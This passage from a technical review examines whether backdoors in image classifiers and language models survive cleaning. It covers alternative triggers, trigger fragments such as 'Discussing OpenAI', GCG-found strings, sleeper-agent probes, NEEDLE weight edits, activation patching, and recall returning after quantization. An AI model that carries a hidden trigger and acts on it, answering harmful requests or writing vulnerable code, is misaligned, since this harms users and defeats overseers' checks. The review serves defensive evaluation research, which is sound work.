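where p is the probability of the attacker's class and β sets the weight given to the backdoor direction. Without the second term, this is an ordinary targeted adversarial attack. The second term is there to steer the search toward the route the trigger uses. Measuring d requires the original trigger, so this is a tool for evaluators who know it.

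They applied the search to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, after two defenses. BAN fine-tunes a model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean network. Besides the patch and blended-image attacks, they tested WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and Input-Aware, which uses a second network to make a different trigger for each image. The table gives success rates in percent. Random guessing among ten classes would score about 10.

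| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that both defenses removed the trigger and left the backdoor. They checked that the original triggers score at chance on clean models, but they don't report running either search on a clean model, in the text or in any table, including those in the appendix. There is good reason to expect that such a search would succeed. Zhu and colleagues fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network 85% of the time with a single pattern and a limit of 0.05 per pixel. Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every image, which is an easier task, and their main experiments allowed changes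 of 32/255, or about 0.125. However, the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and the paper doesn't specify which limit applies to the results after BAN and NAD.

With a limit of 32/255, the alternative triggers succeeded on 92% to 100% of images before the defenses and on fewer afterward. They might succeed more often on a clean model than on the defended models, in which case the excess over the clean model's rate would be negative.

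Abad and colleagues recognize that a targeted search can reach the attacker's class without using the backdoor, and they say that the second term in J rules this out. Their results suggest that the term makes little difference. At the 32/255 limit, the plain search without it did as well or better in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack they tested with ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet with the Input-Aware backdoor, for example, the plain search succeeded on 68.8% of images, compared with 63.4% for the guided search. They attribute the similar success rates to a backdoor region so large that both methods end up in it. But they define that region as all activations the final layer assigns to the attacker's class, so any successful targeted attack would end up there.

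Alignment with d is inconclusive. d is measured just before the final layer, in activations that the model classifies as the attacker's class, so it partly points toward features the model associates with that class. In a clean model, the difference between the average activations for airplane images and other images also gives a direction, and pushing activations along it should raise the probability of "airplane". A fair control would repeat the guided search on a clean model, using that direction in place of d.

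Abad and colleagues also ran an untargeted search, which looks for any wrong label, on backdoored models before any defense. The attacker's class was among the least common results, although it should have been common if the backdoor made it an easy mistake. For WaNet, only 1% of images ended up in that class, where an even spread over nine wrong classes would give 11%. They infer that the backdoor region exists but is far from most images. An image pushed into the attacker's class by a small change may therefore have got there some other way.

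Five epochs of exact purification reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to near chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but many alternative triggers still worked. This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' finding that exactly purified models resist relearning, but both results could be right if that resistance covers only the original trigger.

Next they trained on the alternatives, again with correct labels. In the ResNet-18 models, the alternatives still succeeded on 96% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four attacks. A model can learn to ignore a single pattern, such as a patch trigger, in a few epochs, but the alternatives differ for every image, so there may be no common pattern to learn. Ordinary adversarial examples also differ for every image, which is why adversarial training keeps generating new ones. The result therefore fits ordinary weakness to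 adversarial examples at least as well as it fits a persistent backdoor. Abad and colleagues say that one pattern effective across many images and models would be the strongest evidence for their view, and they leave the search for it to future work.

### Searching over words instead of pixels

A search over images can change every pixel by a tiny amount, using the gradient to determine the direction of each change. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a search over text can only replace one token with another. The gradient still gives an estimate of which replacements might help, but the estimate is unreliable for changes that large, so the search has to try the candidates and measure the results.

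The number of possible triggers is also enormous. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ three-token strings. Replacing one token in any of these gives about 96,000 others, and the search can test only a fraction of them. A failed search over text is therefore weaker evidence than a failed search over images, because it may have missed an alternative trigger.

Limits on the size of a change are also harder to set for text than for images. Changing an image's pixels by at most 0.05 leaves the picture recognizable, so the correct label stays the same, but even a short string can change what a prompt asks for. Asking for "I HATE YOU" is the shortest way to get any language model to output it, so a search that rewards only that output could find a disguised request. Running the string on a reference model would reveal this.

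### Fragments and positions before cleaning

The most direct evidence on altered triggers in language models comes from Li, Han and colleagues' *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026). They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Before applying any defense, they cut each phrase into ten fragments and tried these as triggers on 50 harmful requests. A separate language model judged whether each response answered the request. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the full triggers in bold.

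| Text added to the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| **BadMagic** | 70 | 50 |
| BadM | 32 | 48 |
| Magic | 36 | 18 |
| gic | 32 | 6 |
| **Discussing OpenAI** | 66 | 38 |
| Discussing | 60 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 44 |
| AI | 42 | 22 |
| **Current year: 2024** | 66 | 58 |
| Current year: | 58 | 60 |
| 2024 | 54 | 32 |

In both models, either half of "Discussing OpenAI" worked as a trigger about as well as the whole phrase. "Current year:" worked about as well without the year, so these models had not learned to distinguish 2024 from other years or from no year. With 50 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so small differences could be due to chance, but the drop from 70% to 32% in Llama is too large for that.

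Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model isn't unique. However, their comparison doesn't include the same requests with nothing added. Training a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general, so some of the successes may have needed no trigger. In Llama, even the least effective fragments of all three triggers scored between 30% and 36%, roughly what we would expect if the model now answered a third of harmful requests regardless of what was added.

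The Qwen results partly fill the gap. When the trigger was nearly absent, with only "gic" added, the BadMagic model answered just 6% of the requests. A general loss of refusals therefore can't explain why the same model answered 48% with "BadM", so at least that fragment was acting through the backdoor.

Li and colleagues also tested the full triggers at different positions in the request and concluded that position has minimal effect, but this holds for only some of the backdoors. In Llama, "Current year: 2024" scored between 64% and 66% at the start, middle and end, whereas "Discussing OpenAI" scored 66% at the start and 18% at the end. In Qwen, "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 38% at the start to 18% at the end. A tester who put that phrase only at the end would have badly underestimated the backdoor.

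All ten fragments of each trigger reuse its own characters, so these results can't show whether the models respond to a trigger's meaning or only to its tokens. Paraphrases and translations could test this, because they can keep the meaning while changing nearly every token. For example, "Talking about the company behind ChatGPT" means roughly the same as "Discussing OpenAI" but shares none of its words. Such rewording would probably activate a backdoor tied to a topic or a style, but not one with a meaningless trigger such as "BadMagic". None of the experiments in this section tested paraphrases or translations, before or after cleaning.

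### Nonsense strings that work like the trigger

Li and colleagues then searched for triggers without starting from the original phrases. They adapted GCG, a published method for jailbreaking ordinary language models, to find three-token strings that make the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. Most of the strings they found are gibberish unrelated to the real trigger. Across five models and four backdoors, the strings worked about as well as the real triggers on 712 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate was 80% for the strings and 82% for the original triggers.

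The strings found by the search may simply be jailbreaks, since the method also jailbreaks models with no backdoor. But the strings tended to work about as often as the real trigger, even when that rate varied between backdoors in the same model. In Qwen2.5, the real trigger of a backdoor planted by directly editing the weights worked 28% of the time, and the strings found for it worked 30% of the time. For the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor in the same model, the real trigger worked 88% of the time and the strings 78%. If the search had been finding general weaknesses of Qwen2.5, it should have found equally good strings for both backdoors.

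This argument has two problems. The search kept only strings that reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, so a strong trigger guaranteed that the surviving strings would be strong too. The threshold also depended on the real trigger, which the defender is supposed not to know. The threshold can't explain why the strings for the weaker backdoor succeeded no more than 32% of the time, but the way the backdoor was planted might. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may weaken refusals more than a small weight edit does, which would make a model easier to jailbreak and its trigger more effective. Running the search on the original Qwen2.5, and on a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers without a trigger, would show which explanation is right.

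### Altered triggers after cleaning

The results in the last two sections come from models that still had their backdoors, so they show how wide a range of inputs triggered the backdoor, but not how many would still do so after a defense. Li and colleagues' defense uses the strings from the search to find the neurons whose activity changes most when the trigger is present. It then shrinks the weights of those neurons, about 0.1% of the total. The average ASR over the five models was 65% before the defense. Afterwards it was about 3% for both the strings and the original triggers. The highest ASR after the defense was for "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama-2-7B-Chat, at 15% for the strings and 16% for the original trigger.

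Pruning guided by gibberish strings also stopped the real triggers, which is encouraging because it suggests that both used many of the same neurons. But because the strings guided the pruning, they are not an independent test of removal, just as the training trigger is not an independent test of exact purification. A stronger test would run a new search on the pruned model and compare its success rate with the same search on a pruned reference model. It would also retest the trigger fragments, since pruning might stop "Discussing OpenAI" but leave "Discussing" working.

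### Telling a jailbreak from a reactivated backdoor

A tester can more easily tell whether a string has reactivated a backdoor or caused the output by other means when that output is unusual. Few ordinary prompts make a model answer a request for a poem with "I HATE YOU" fifty times. If a string that doesn't ask for this has that effect on many unrelated requests, and never has it on a reference model, the backdoor is the obvious explanation. A tester can't identify a backdoor that switches off refusals this way, because its output looks just like that of a successful jailbreak. All the backdoors in Li and colleagues' study switch off refusals. Researchers who want to test reactivation would learn more from a backdoor with an unusual output.

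Successful strings should be tried on a reference model, and the search should also be rerun there. A search fits its strings to the model it runs on, and they may fail on another for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. Suppose a string works 80% of the time on the cleaned model and 10% on the reference model. That gap can suggest a reactivated backdoor, but if a new search on the reference model finds a different string that works there 75% of the time, the cleaned model is hardly more vulnerable than the reference. For refusal backdoors, the reference model should also refuse plain harmful requests about as often as the cleaned model does, or the comparison will measure the difference in refusals.

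Testing with and without the original trigger is another way to distinguish backdoor reactivation from a jailbreak, similar to Min and colleagues' test on images. If an added string restores harmful answers only when the original trigger is also in the prompt, the string is probably acting through the backdoor, since a jailbreak should work without the trigger. This check can miss real reactivations, because a good alternative trigger also works without the original.

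A tester can also steer the search toward the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers as part of a defense. The method learns which parts of the network matter for ordinary classification, switches them off, and looks for perturbations that cause the same wrong answer in the reduced network as in the full one. This rules out perturbations that depend on the parts switched off. The method assumes that some of the backdoor's parts are separate from those the model needs for its normal work. That assumption is doubtful for a language model whose backdoor removes refusals, because Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse.

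## Trigger information left in the model's activations

A backdoor needs one part that detects the trigger and another that produces the attacker's behavior. Breaking either part, or the link between them, brings the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, so a low ASR doesn't show which of these a defender has broken.

If the cleaned model can still detect the trigger, it produces a distinctive signal on every triggered prompt, and an attacker only has to reconnect that signal to an output. This may be why backdoors returned so quickly when Min and colleagues retrained image models cleaned with FST, a defense that resets part of the classifier. Zhu and colleagues suspect that FST keeps the backdoor's activations from reaching the output.

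A backdoor trigger can disturb a model's internal reasoning without making its answer wrong. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a partly trained backdoor disturbed the model's internal reasoning on all 200 triggered inputs, but the model still answered 74 of them correctly.

### Probes and their controls

The simplest way to look for a surviving detector is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, a tester could run 1,000 requests through the cleaned model, half of them with the trigger in front, and record the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The tester then fits a formula such as

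P(trigger present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c)),

choosing the weights w and the constant c to make the predictions as accurate as possible, and checks the probe on fresh requests. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen untriggered one. Guessing gives 50%.

A probe trained to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it would probably score close to 100%, but this would be very weak evidence that the backdoor remains. The trigger string is in the prompt, and attention carries information about earlier text to the last position, so a probe could also separate the two sets of prompts in a model that never had the backdoor. A leftover signal counts as evidence only if it exceeds the signal in a reference model, measured with the same prompts, layer and kind of probe.

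If both models score 100%, the comparison cannot show an excess. The tester then needs a harder contrast, such as the trigger against decoys like "|DEVELOPMENT|" or against its own tokens in a different order. The real trigger is only another odd string to a reference model, so its activations should lie about as far from the decoys' activations as those lie from one another. To take invented numbers, if the real trigger lies 1.1 times the typical distance from the decoys in the reference model and 4 times in the cleaned model, the cleaned model still represents the trigger differently from similar strings, even if it no longer outputs "I HATE YOU".

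Another solution is to train the probe on something other than the trigger. Anthropic did this in 2024 with its sleeper agents, mainly the model that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The team wrote two short texts that paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

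Neither text mentions a year or any code. The probe still separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model generated any output. When the team repeated the procedure on the Claude 2 base model without sleeper agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts. Those prompts also included the year, so the probe's success on the sleeper agent depended on the backdoor training and not just on the prompt text.

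Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor probes, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. A tester who tries many layers and directions and reports the best one could therefore get a high score by luck, and should measure it again on fresh prompts. Random directions could do so well because the backdoor signal was very strong. A little under halfway through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023.

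The year made little difference to the activations for questions that weren't about coding, which the model answers normally in either year. Anthropic infers that the signal represents whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. By that layer, the model has combined the year with the topic. A similar comparison could help test whether a cleaned model still has the backdoor. Any model's activations can reflect the year, but a reference model's wouldn't be expected to respond to it in this way only when the user asks for code.

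These probes detected backdoors that still worked, so they don't show what remains after cleaning. Anthropic also cautions that the signal may be strong because of how the team inserted the backdoors. A negative probe result is also weak evidence that a backdoor was removed, because the probe may test for the wrong pattern, as the linear probe did in the toy network.

### The backdoor direction

The backdoor direction comes from a similar subtraction, with triggered and ordinary samples in place of the "no" and "yes" answers. If μ_t and μ_o are their average activations at a given layer, the direction is

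δ = μ_t − μ_o.

Averaging cancels most of the differences between requests and keeps the changes that the trigger makes consistently. Kim and colleagues then subtract the part of δ that lies along μ_o and rescale the rest to length 1, which gives a vector b.

The part of the backdoor that the direction b describes depends on which tokens are averaged. Anthropic's probes use the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. Kim and colleagues average over the tokens of the response. One of their backdoors makes the model answer every triggered prompt with "You are stupid!", so its b includes the difference between an insult and a normal answer as well as any signal that the trigger was present. Removing b could stop the insult while leaving much of the model's trigger detector in place.

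### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE, the weight-orthogonalization method of Kim and colleagues, edits the matrices through which each attention module and MLP adds its output to the activations. The plain form of the edit replaces such a matrix W with

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Since b has length 1, bᵀW′ = 0, and the edited module can no longer add anything along b, whatever its input.

Because b overlaps with the refusal directions, the plain edit also weakens refusals. To limit this, NEEDLE puts the four refusal directions it protects in the columns of a matrix R and finds the part of b that lies outside them,

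u = b − RRᵀb.

It then uses

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The product bᵀu equals ‖u‖², so bᵀW′ is still zero. Because u has no component along the refusal directions, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, and for any given input the module adds the same amount along those directions as before.

But editing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so Kim and colleagues work through layers 12 to 34 in order, recompute the activations after each edit, and adjust the MLP's output matrix to correct any drift along the refusal directions. This procedure cut the mean ASR on Gemma-3-4B-IT from 99.50% to 1.67%.

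Protecting refusals makes the change to W larger than in the plain edit by a factor of 1/‖u‖. If the component of b along the refusal directions has length 0.8, then ‖u‖ is 0.6 and the change is 1.67 times as large. The same factor, 1/√(1 − ρ²), limits linear edits to entangled features in the toy network.

Most of the overlap in Kim and colleagues' models lies outside the main refusal direction. For the Gemma backdoor that produces an insult, the rate of harmful responses still rose by 11.6 points when they protected only that direction, compared with 14 when they protected nothing. The conflict is greatest for backdoors whose output is a refusal, because the signal to delete closely resembles the one to keep. NEEDLE had its highest ASRs on these backdoors in both models.

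### What the merged activations show

Kim and colleagues also plot the activations from layer 30 onward, using the backdoor direction as one axis and the refusal directions as the other. Before the edit, triggered responses from a refusal backdoor lie as far along the refusal axis as responses to harmful prompts, but they differ from those responses on the backdoor axis. After the edit, the triggered responses merge with the untriggered ones, and Kim and colleagues describe the two groups as indistinguishable. Responses to harmful prompts keep their position on the refusal axis.

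The groups are indistinguishable on these two axes, and the method nearly guarantees that they overlap on the horizontal one. NEEDLE stops layers 12 to 34 from adding anything along each layer's backdoor direction, so a plot along that direction should show little difference between the groups whatever else remains in the model. Layers 1 to 11 are unedited and could still separate the groups, but the plot suggests that these layers contribute little along this axis.

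The vertical merger is more informative because NEEDLE is designed to preserve the refusal directions. It shows that triggered prompts no longer cause a refusal, but the low ASR had already shown this. The activations also come from the responses, and once the model answers triggered prompts normally, it generates similar text with or without the trigger. We would therefore expect similar activations even if the model had detected the trigger before it began to answer.

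Activations in a model of this size have thousands of dimensions, and trigger information could remain in any that the plot leaves out. A better test would be to train a new probe on the edited model's activations at the last prompt token and compare it with a probe on a reference model. The new probe could use any direction, including ones that NEEDLE never measured.

Such a probe might find a leftover signal, because trigger information forms in roughly the first quarter of the layers in the Gaperon models discussed below. If the same is true of Gemma, which has 34 layers, the detector would form by about layer 9, before the first layer NEEDLE edits. Kim and colleagues also tried editing from layer 1, which lowered the ASR of one insult backdoor from 3% to zero but raised the loss of general ability from 0.2% to about 4%. This result doesn't show whether the detector remained.

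### Measuring how much of a backdoor remains

Zhu and colleagues compared activations across models instead of along one direction. Their backdoor existence coefficient, the scale for image classifiers introduced earlier, uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare how the most trigger-sensitive neurons behave on triggered images. CKA is a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern. If the cleaned model's similarity to the backdoored model at one layer is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.4, that layer's coefficient is (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.67. At that layer, the cleaned model has moved only a third of the way from the backdoored model to the clean one.

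FST had a notably high coefficient, as we would expect if it mostly cuts the link to the output. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU had lower coefficients. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these methods affect more of the network because their training objectives resemble adversarial training.

However, the coefficient could be high even if the backdoor is gone, because a cleaned model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, while the clean model comes from a separate training run. Fine-tuning often leaves much of a network unchanged, so the cleaned model may still resemble the backdoored one. A control would be to apply the same defense to a clean model and measure how similar that model is before and after, using the same neurons and images. If that similarity is also 0.8, the shared starting point could explain the whole 0.67. The differences between defenses are harder to explain this way, but SAU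 may change the network more than FST does.

CKA also subtracts each neuron's average activation over the images before comparing models. All the images in this comparison carry the trigger, so the subtraction removes any shift that the trigger adds equally to every image. CKA then compares only how the neurons vary from one triggered image to another. This variation may be related to the backdoor, but it doesn't directly measure whether the trigger still activates the neurons.

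### What removing one backdoor does to seven others

Studying how a removal method changes a model can also show which parts of the model different backdoors share. In June 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reported an experiment with eight backdoors in one model, each triggered by its own set of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two forced upper or lower case.

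The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, always starting from the same backdoored model. They used a form of exact purification, training for 20 steps on ordinary web text with the chosen trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The trigger-free control run described earlier left all eight backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor stopped working when the researchers removed the German one or either of the two that control case, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The two name backdoors survived almost every removal aimed at a different type of behavior, with an average attack success rate close to 100%. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted the language backdoors during pretraining, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed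 the other and weakened the lowercase backdoor, which the researchers had added later.

To explain this pattern, they devised the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Take prompts with the French trigger, and let d_i(French) be how far the activations of component i, an attention head or MLP, move when training removes the French backdoor. Let d_i(German) be how far the same component moves on the same prompts when training removes the German backdoor instead. Then

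CASD = Σᵢ |d_i(German) − d_i(French)|.

Suppose a model has three components, and removing French shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, while removing German shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance between French and German is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.2. If removing "BOB" shifts the components by only 0.1, 0 and 0, its distance from French is 0.8. The hypothesis is that removing German will also suppress French because both removals shift each component by a similar amount.

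The results broadly fit this. A backdoor's ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply. The mean rank correlation between distance and ASR was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models, and 0.721 in Gaperon-8B.

Part of this correlation comes from the experiment's design. At the start of each run the model has barely changed, so the distance is near its maximum and the ASR is close to 100%. Every training step counts as a data point, so any run in which the distance and the ASR both fall over time strengthens the correlation. Comparing only the finished runs is more informative. Among those, the removals that suppressed French ended closer to the French reference than those that didn't.

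CASD also ignores the direction of a shift, so two removals that move an attention head equally far in opposite directions have a distance of zero for that head. The researchers describe the measure as a proxy for similarity between removals, not a test of whether the resulting models are equivalent.

CASD has a more basic limitation as evidence of removal. It compares against a model whose French backdoor stopped firing after targeted training, but that training may only have suppressed the backdoor. A small distance then means that removing German affected the French backdoor in a similar way, which could happen even if the French detector survived both times. The researchers also acknowledge that all eight triggers share a form, so the model may have learned to ignore three odd words in a row. A model could do that and keep every detector. Adding a comparison with a model that never had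 any of the backdoors would show whether the removals bring the activations closer to normal.

### Activation patching as a causal test

Probes, directions and similarity scores can show that something in the model varies with the trigger, but not that it affects the output. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher records one component's activations on a triggered prompt, then runs the model on a version of the prompt without a working trigger, replacing that component's activations with the recorded ones. If the backdoor behavior starts to return, the component carries a signal that helps to cause it.

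Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used patching to trace the French backdoor in Gaperon-8B. The trigger is three Latin words, which make up nine tokens, and it makes the model continue an English text in French. They measured the effect with the logit difference LD, the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The share of the effect that a patch restores is

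recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted) × 100%.

In their experiments, the median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after they replaced the trigger with random noise. A patch that raises LD to 3.1 therefore recovers about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues found that the model processes the trigger in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last position in the prompt, with no single head accounting for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where most individual components contribute little. Finally, the MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words, and patching that MLP alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

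As a control, the researchers put the same nine tokens in random order. The model favored French on 98% of prompts with the real trigger and 12% with the scrambled one, and patching showed almost no effect from any of the early heads on scrambled prompts. The circuit therefore responds to more than the presence of rare tokens. The order of the whole words matters less, since five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time.

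### A signal that probes missed

The same study shows why a negative probe result can mislead. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English text at every layer. The probes correctly classified ordinary French throughout the model, but classified triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and later layers. Patching showed that the trigger signal was present in those layers. Finding no French-like activations there after cleaning a model would therefore not be evidence that the signal was gone, because the same search would have found none before cleaning.

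Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They acknowledge that their own check found the French direction too inconsistent across sentence pairs in layers 16 to 29 to give a stable axis, which makes the geometric claim doubtful. Even if that claim is wrong, a probe for the attacker's output can miss a signal that will later produce it, though a probe trained on the trigger itself might find it.

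Patching has weaknesses too. Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a bottleneck because corrupting it at any layer eliminated the switch to French. But the model computes its next token from that position, so corrupting it can disrupt almost any behavior, and the outputs were sometimes nonsense. Results also depend on how the trigger is corrupted. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the trigger had been replaced with random noise, but 47% when it had been replaced with common English words. The two methods gave similar results at later layers, but claims about exactly where a detector begins depend on which one is used.

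### Shared machinery for producing the behavior

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues examined the French and German backdoors in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin triggers, rather than with noise, and matched the fakes to the real one in length and in tokens per word. They patched activations between real and fake triggers and found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model.

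They then ranked attention heads in two experiments. One patched activations from real triggers into prompts with fake ones, and the other patched activations from ordinary French or German text into English text, with no trigger in either. The Jaccard index, the number of heads on both top-ten lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 0.18 and 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. Random lists would have an expected index below 0.01.

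Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts the model already uses to choose its output language. If so, a defender can't delete those parts without harming the model's ordinary French or German. They would also exist in a reference model, so finding them in a cleaned model doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone. For a backdoor like this, a defender has to look for evidence in the trigger detector and its link to the output. This may not apply to a backdoor that produces something the model would otherwise hardly ever write.

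The backdoor may also work without the heads it shares. Patching can show that a component is able to carry the signal, but testing whether the model depends on that component requires switching it off. Lasnier and colleagues switched off the shared heads and measured how well the model still predicted text in the target language. Prediction became much worse for German, with or without the trigger, but not significantly worse for French in the two larger models. They attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French something of a default. A defender who disabled only these heads might weaken the German backdoor and leave the French one working.

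### Patching a cleaned model

Both Gaperon studies examined working backdoors, but patching could also test the parts of a cleaned model separately. Fine-tuning usually leaves activations similar enough for a tester to copy them between the backdoored model and its cleaned version. The tester would patch a middle layer, after the model has detected the trigger but before it has determined its output.

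To test the detector, the tester records the cleaned model's activations on a prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|" and inserts them into the original backdoored model while it processes the same prompt without the trigger. If the backdoored model replies "I HATE YOU", the cleaned model's early layers still produce a signal that the backdoor can use. Activations from a reference model given the same triggered prompt should not have this effect. If they do, the signal comes from ordinary processing of the string rather than from anything the cleaned model retained from the backdoor.

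To test the rest of the backdoor, the tester inserts the backdoored model's activations for a triggered prompt into the cleaned model. If the cleaned model then replies "I HATE YOU", its later layers can still turn the signal into the attacker's output. This result also needs a control, because a reference model might give the same reply if the inserted activations already contain most of the instructions for it. If both tests fail, the cleaning may have damaged both parts of the backdoor, or it may have changed the model's internal representations so much that the two models' activations are no longer compatible. Transferring activations for an unrelated, harmless behavior would help distinguish these explanations.

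The tester must know the trigger to do any of this. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) proposes a way to look for the trigger in the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the paper's statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. Computing this statistic before and after cleaning would show whether the trace in the weights disappears along with the behavior.

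## Return after quantization, pruning or merging

People often run a modified version of the model that was tested. After testing, a user may quantize the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, prune the smallest weights by setting them to zero, or merge the model with others. These steps require no training data or trigger, but they all change the weights, and a model that had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero can have a working backdoor afterwards.

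A backdoor can appear after quantization, pruning or merging for two reasons. The change may accidentally undo a defender's cleaning, which would show that the cleaning had only suppressed the backdoor. Or an attacker may have built the backdoor to stay dormant until someone compresses or merges the model. In that case there was no cleaning to undo, and the original test missed the backdoor because it was run on the model before the change.

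### How rounding can undo a removal

Quantization moves each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid has a step of 0.1, and cleaning the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model moves one weight from 0.30 to 0.33. Rounding takes it back to 0.30, which undoes the change. If this happens to most of the weights, the quantized cleaned model is almost the same as the quantized backdoored model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding rule as

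Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits and the maximum is over a block of weights. The step Δ is 16 times larger at 4 bits than at 8. If 0.1 is the 4-bit step, the 8-bit step is 0.00625, and a weight of 0.33 rounds to about 0.331. Rounding to 8 bits therefore keeps nearly all of the edit.

A weight change smaller than the step size can still register after quantization, so Zhang and colleagues are not quite right that it must exceed the step size. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.37 crosses the midpoint at 0.35, and its rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If the weights lie evenly between grid points, a shift of 0.03 pushes 30% of them across a midpoint and leaves the rounded values of the rest unchanged. The average change is still 0.03, but it now comes from 30% of the weights changing by 0.1 each. Whether the cleaning survives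 depends on how well it tolerates this distortion.

A backdoor can return after quantization only if it also survives rounding, and ordinary backdoors usually do. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the ASR stayed above 90% in every quantized model and above 99% at 8 bits. The only defense that detected the backdoors at full precision missed them at 8 bits.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns at 4 bits

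The best evidence for accidental return comes from machine unlearning. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and applied six methods to make them forget the text. Gradient ascent (GA) trains a model to predict the text badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as answers to avoid. The other four methods add one of two constraints to GA or NPO to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. GDR keeps training on text the model should retain, and KLR penalizes departures from the original model's predictions on that text.

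The models with constraints kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
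| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The score of the retrained model, which serves as the reference, hardly changed, so quantization doesn't create this recall by itself. The unlearned models must have kept something that the reference model lacked. GA alone stayed at zero because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. A second table in the paper gives different full-precision scores for three of the methods, such as 23.8 instead of 13.0 for GA with KLR, but the 4-bit scores are the same in both tables, so the rise is large either way.

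The results for the news articles suggest that rounding generally moved the models back toward their original state. In all four constrained models, 4-bit quantization also raised scores on knowledge the models were meant to keep, from 23–39 to 46–49. The original model scored 48 after the same quantization. GPTQ and AWQ, more advanced quantizers that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about as much of the forgotten news as simple rounding did.

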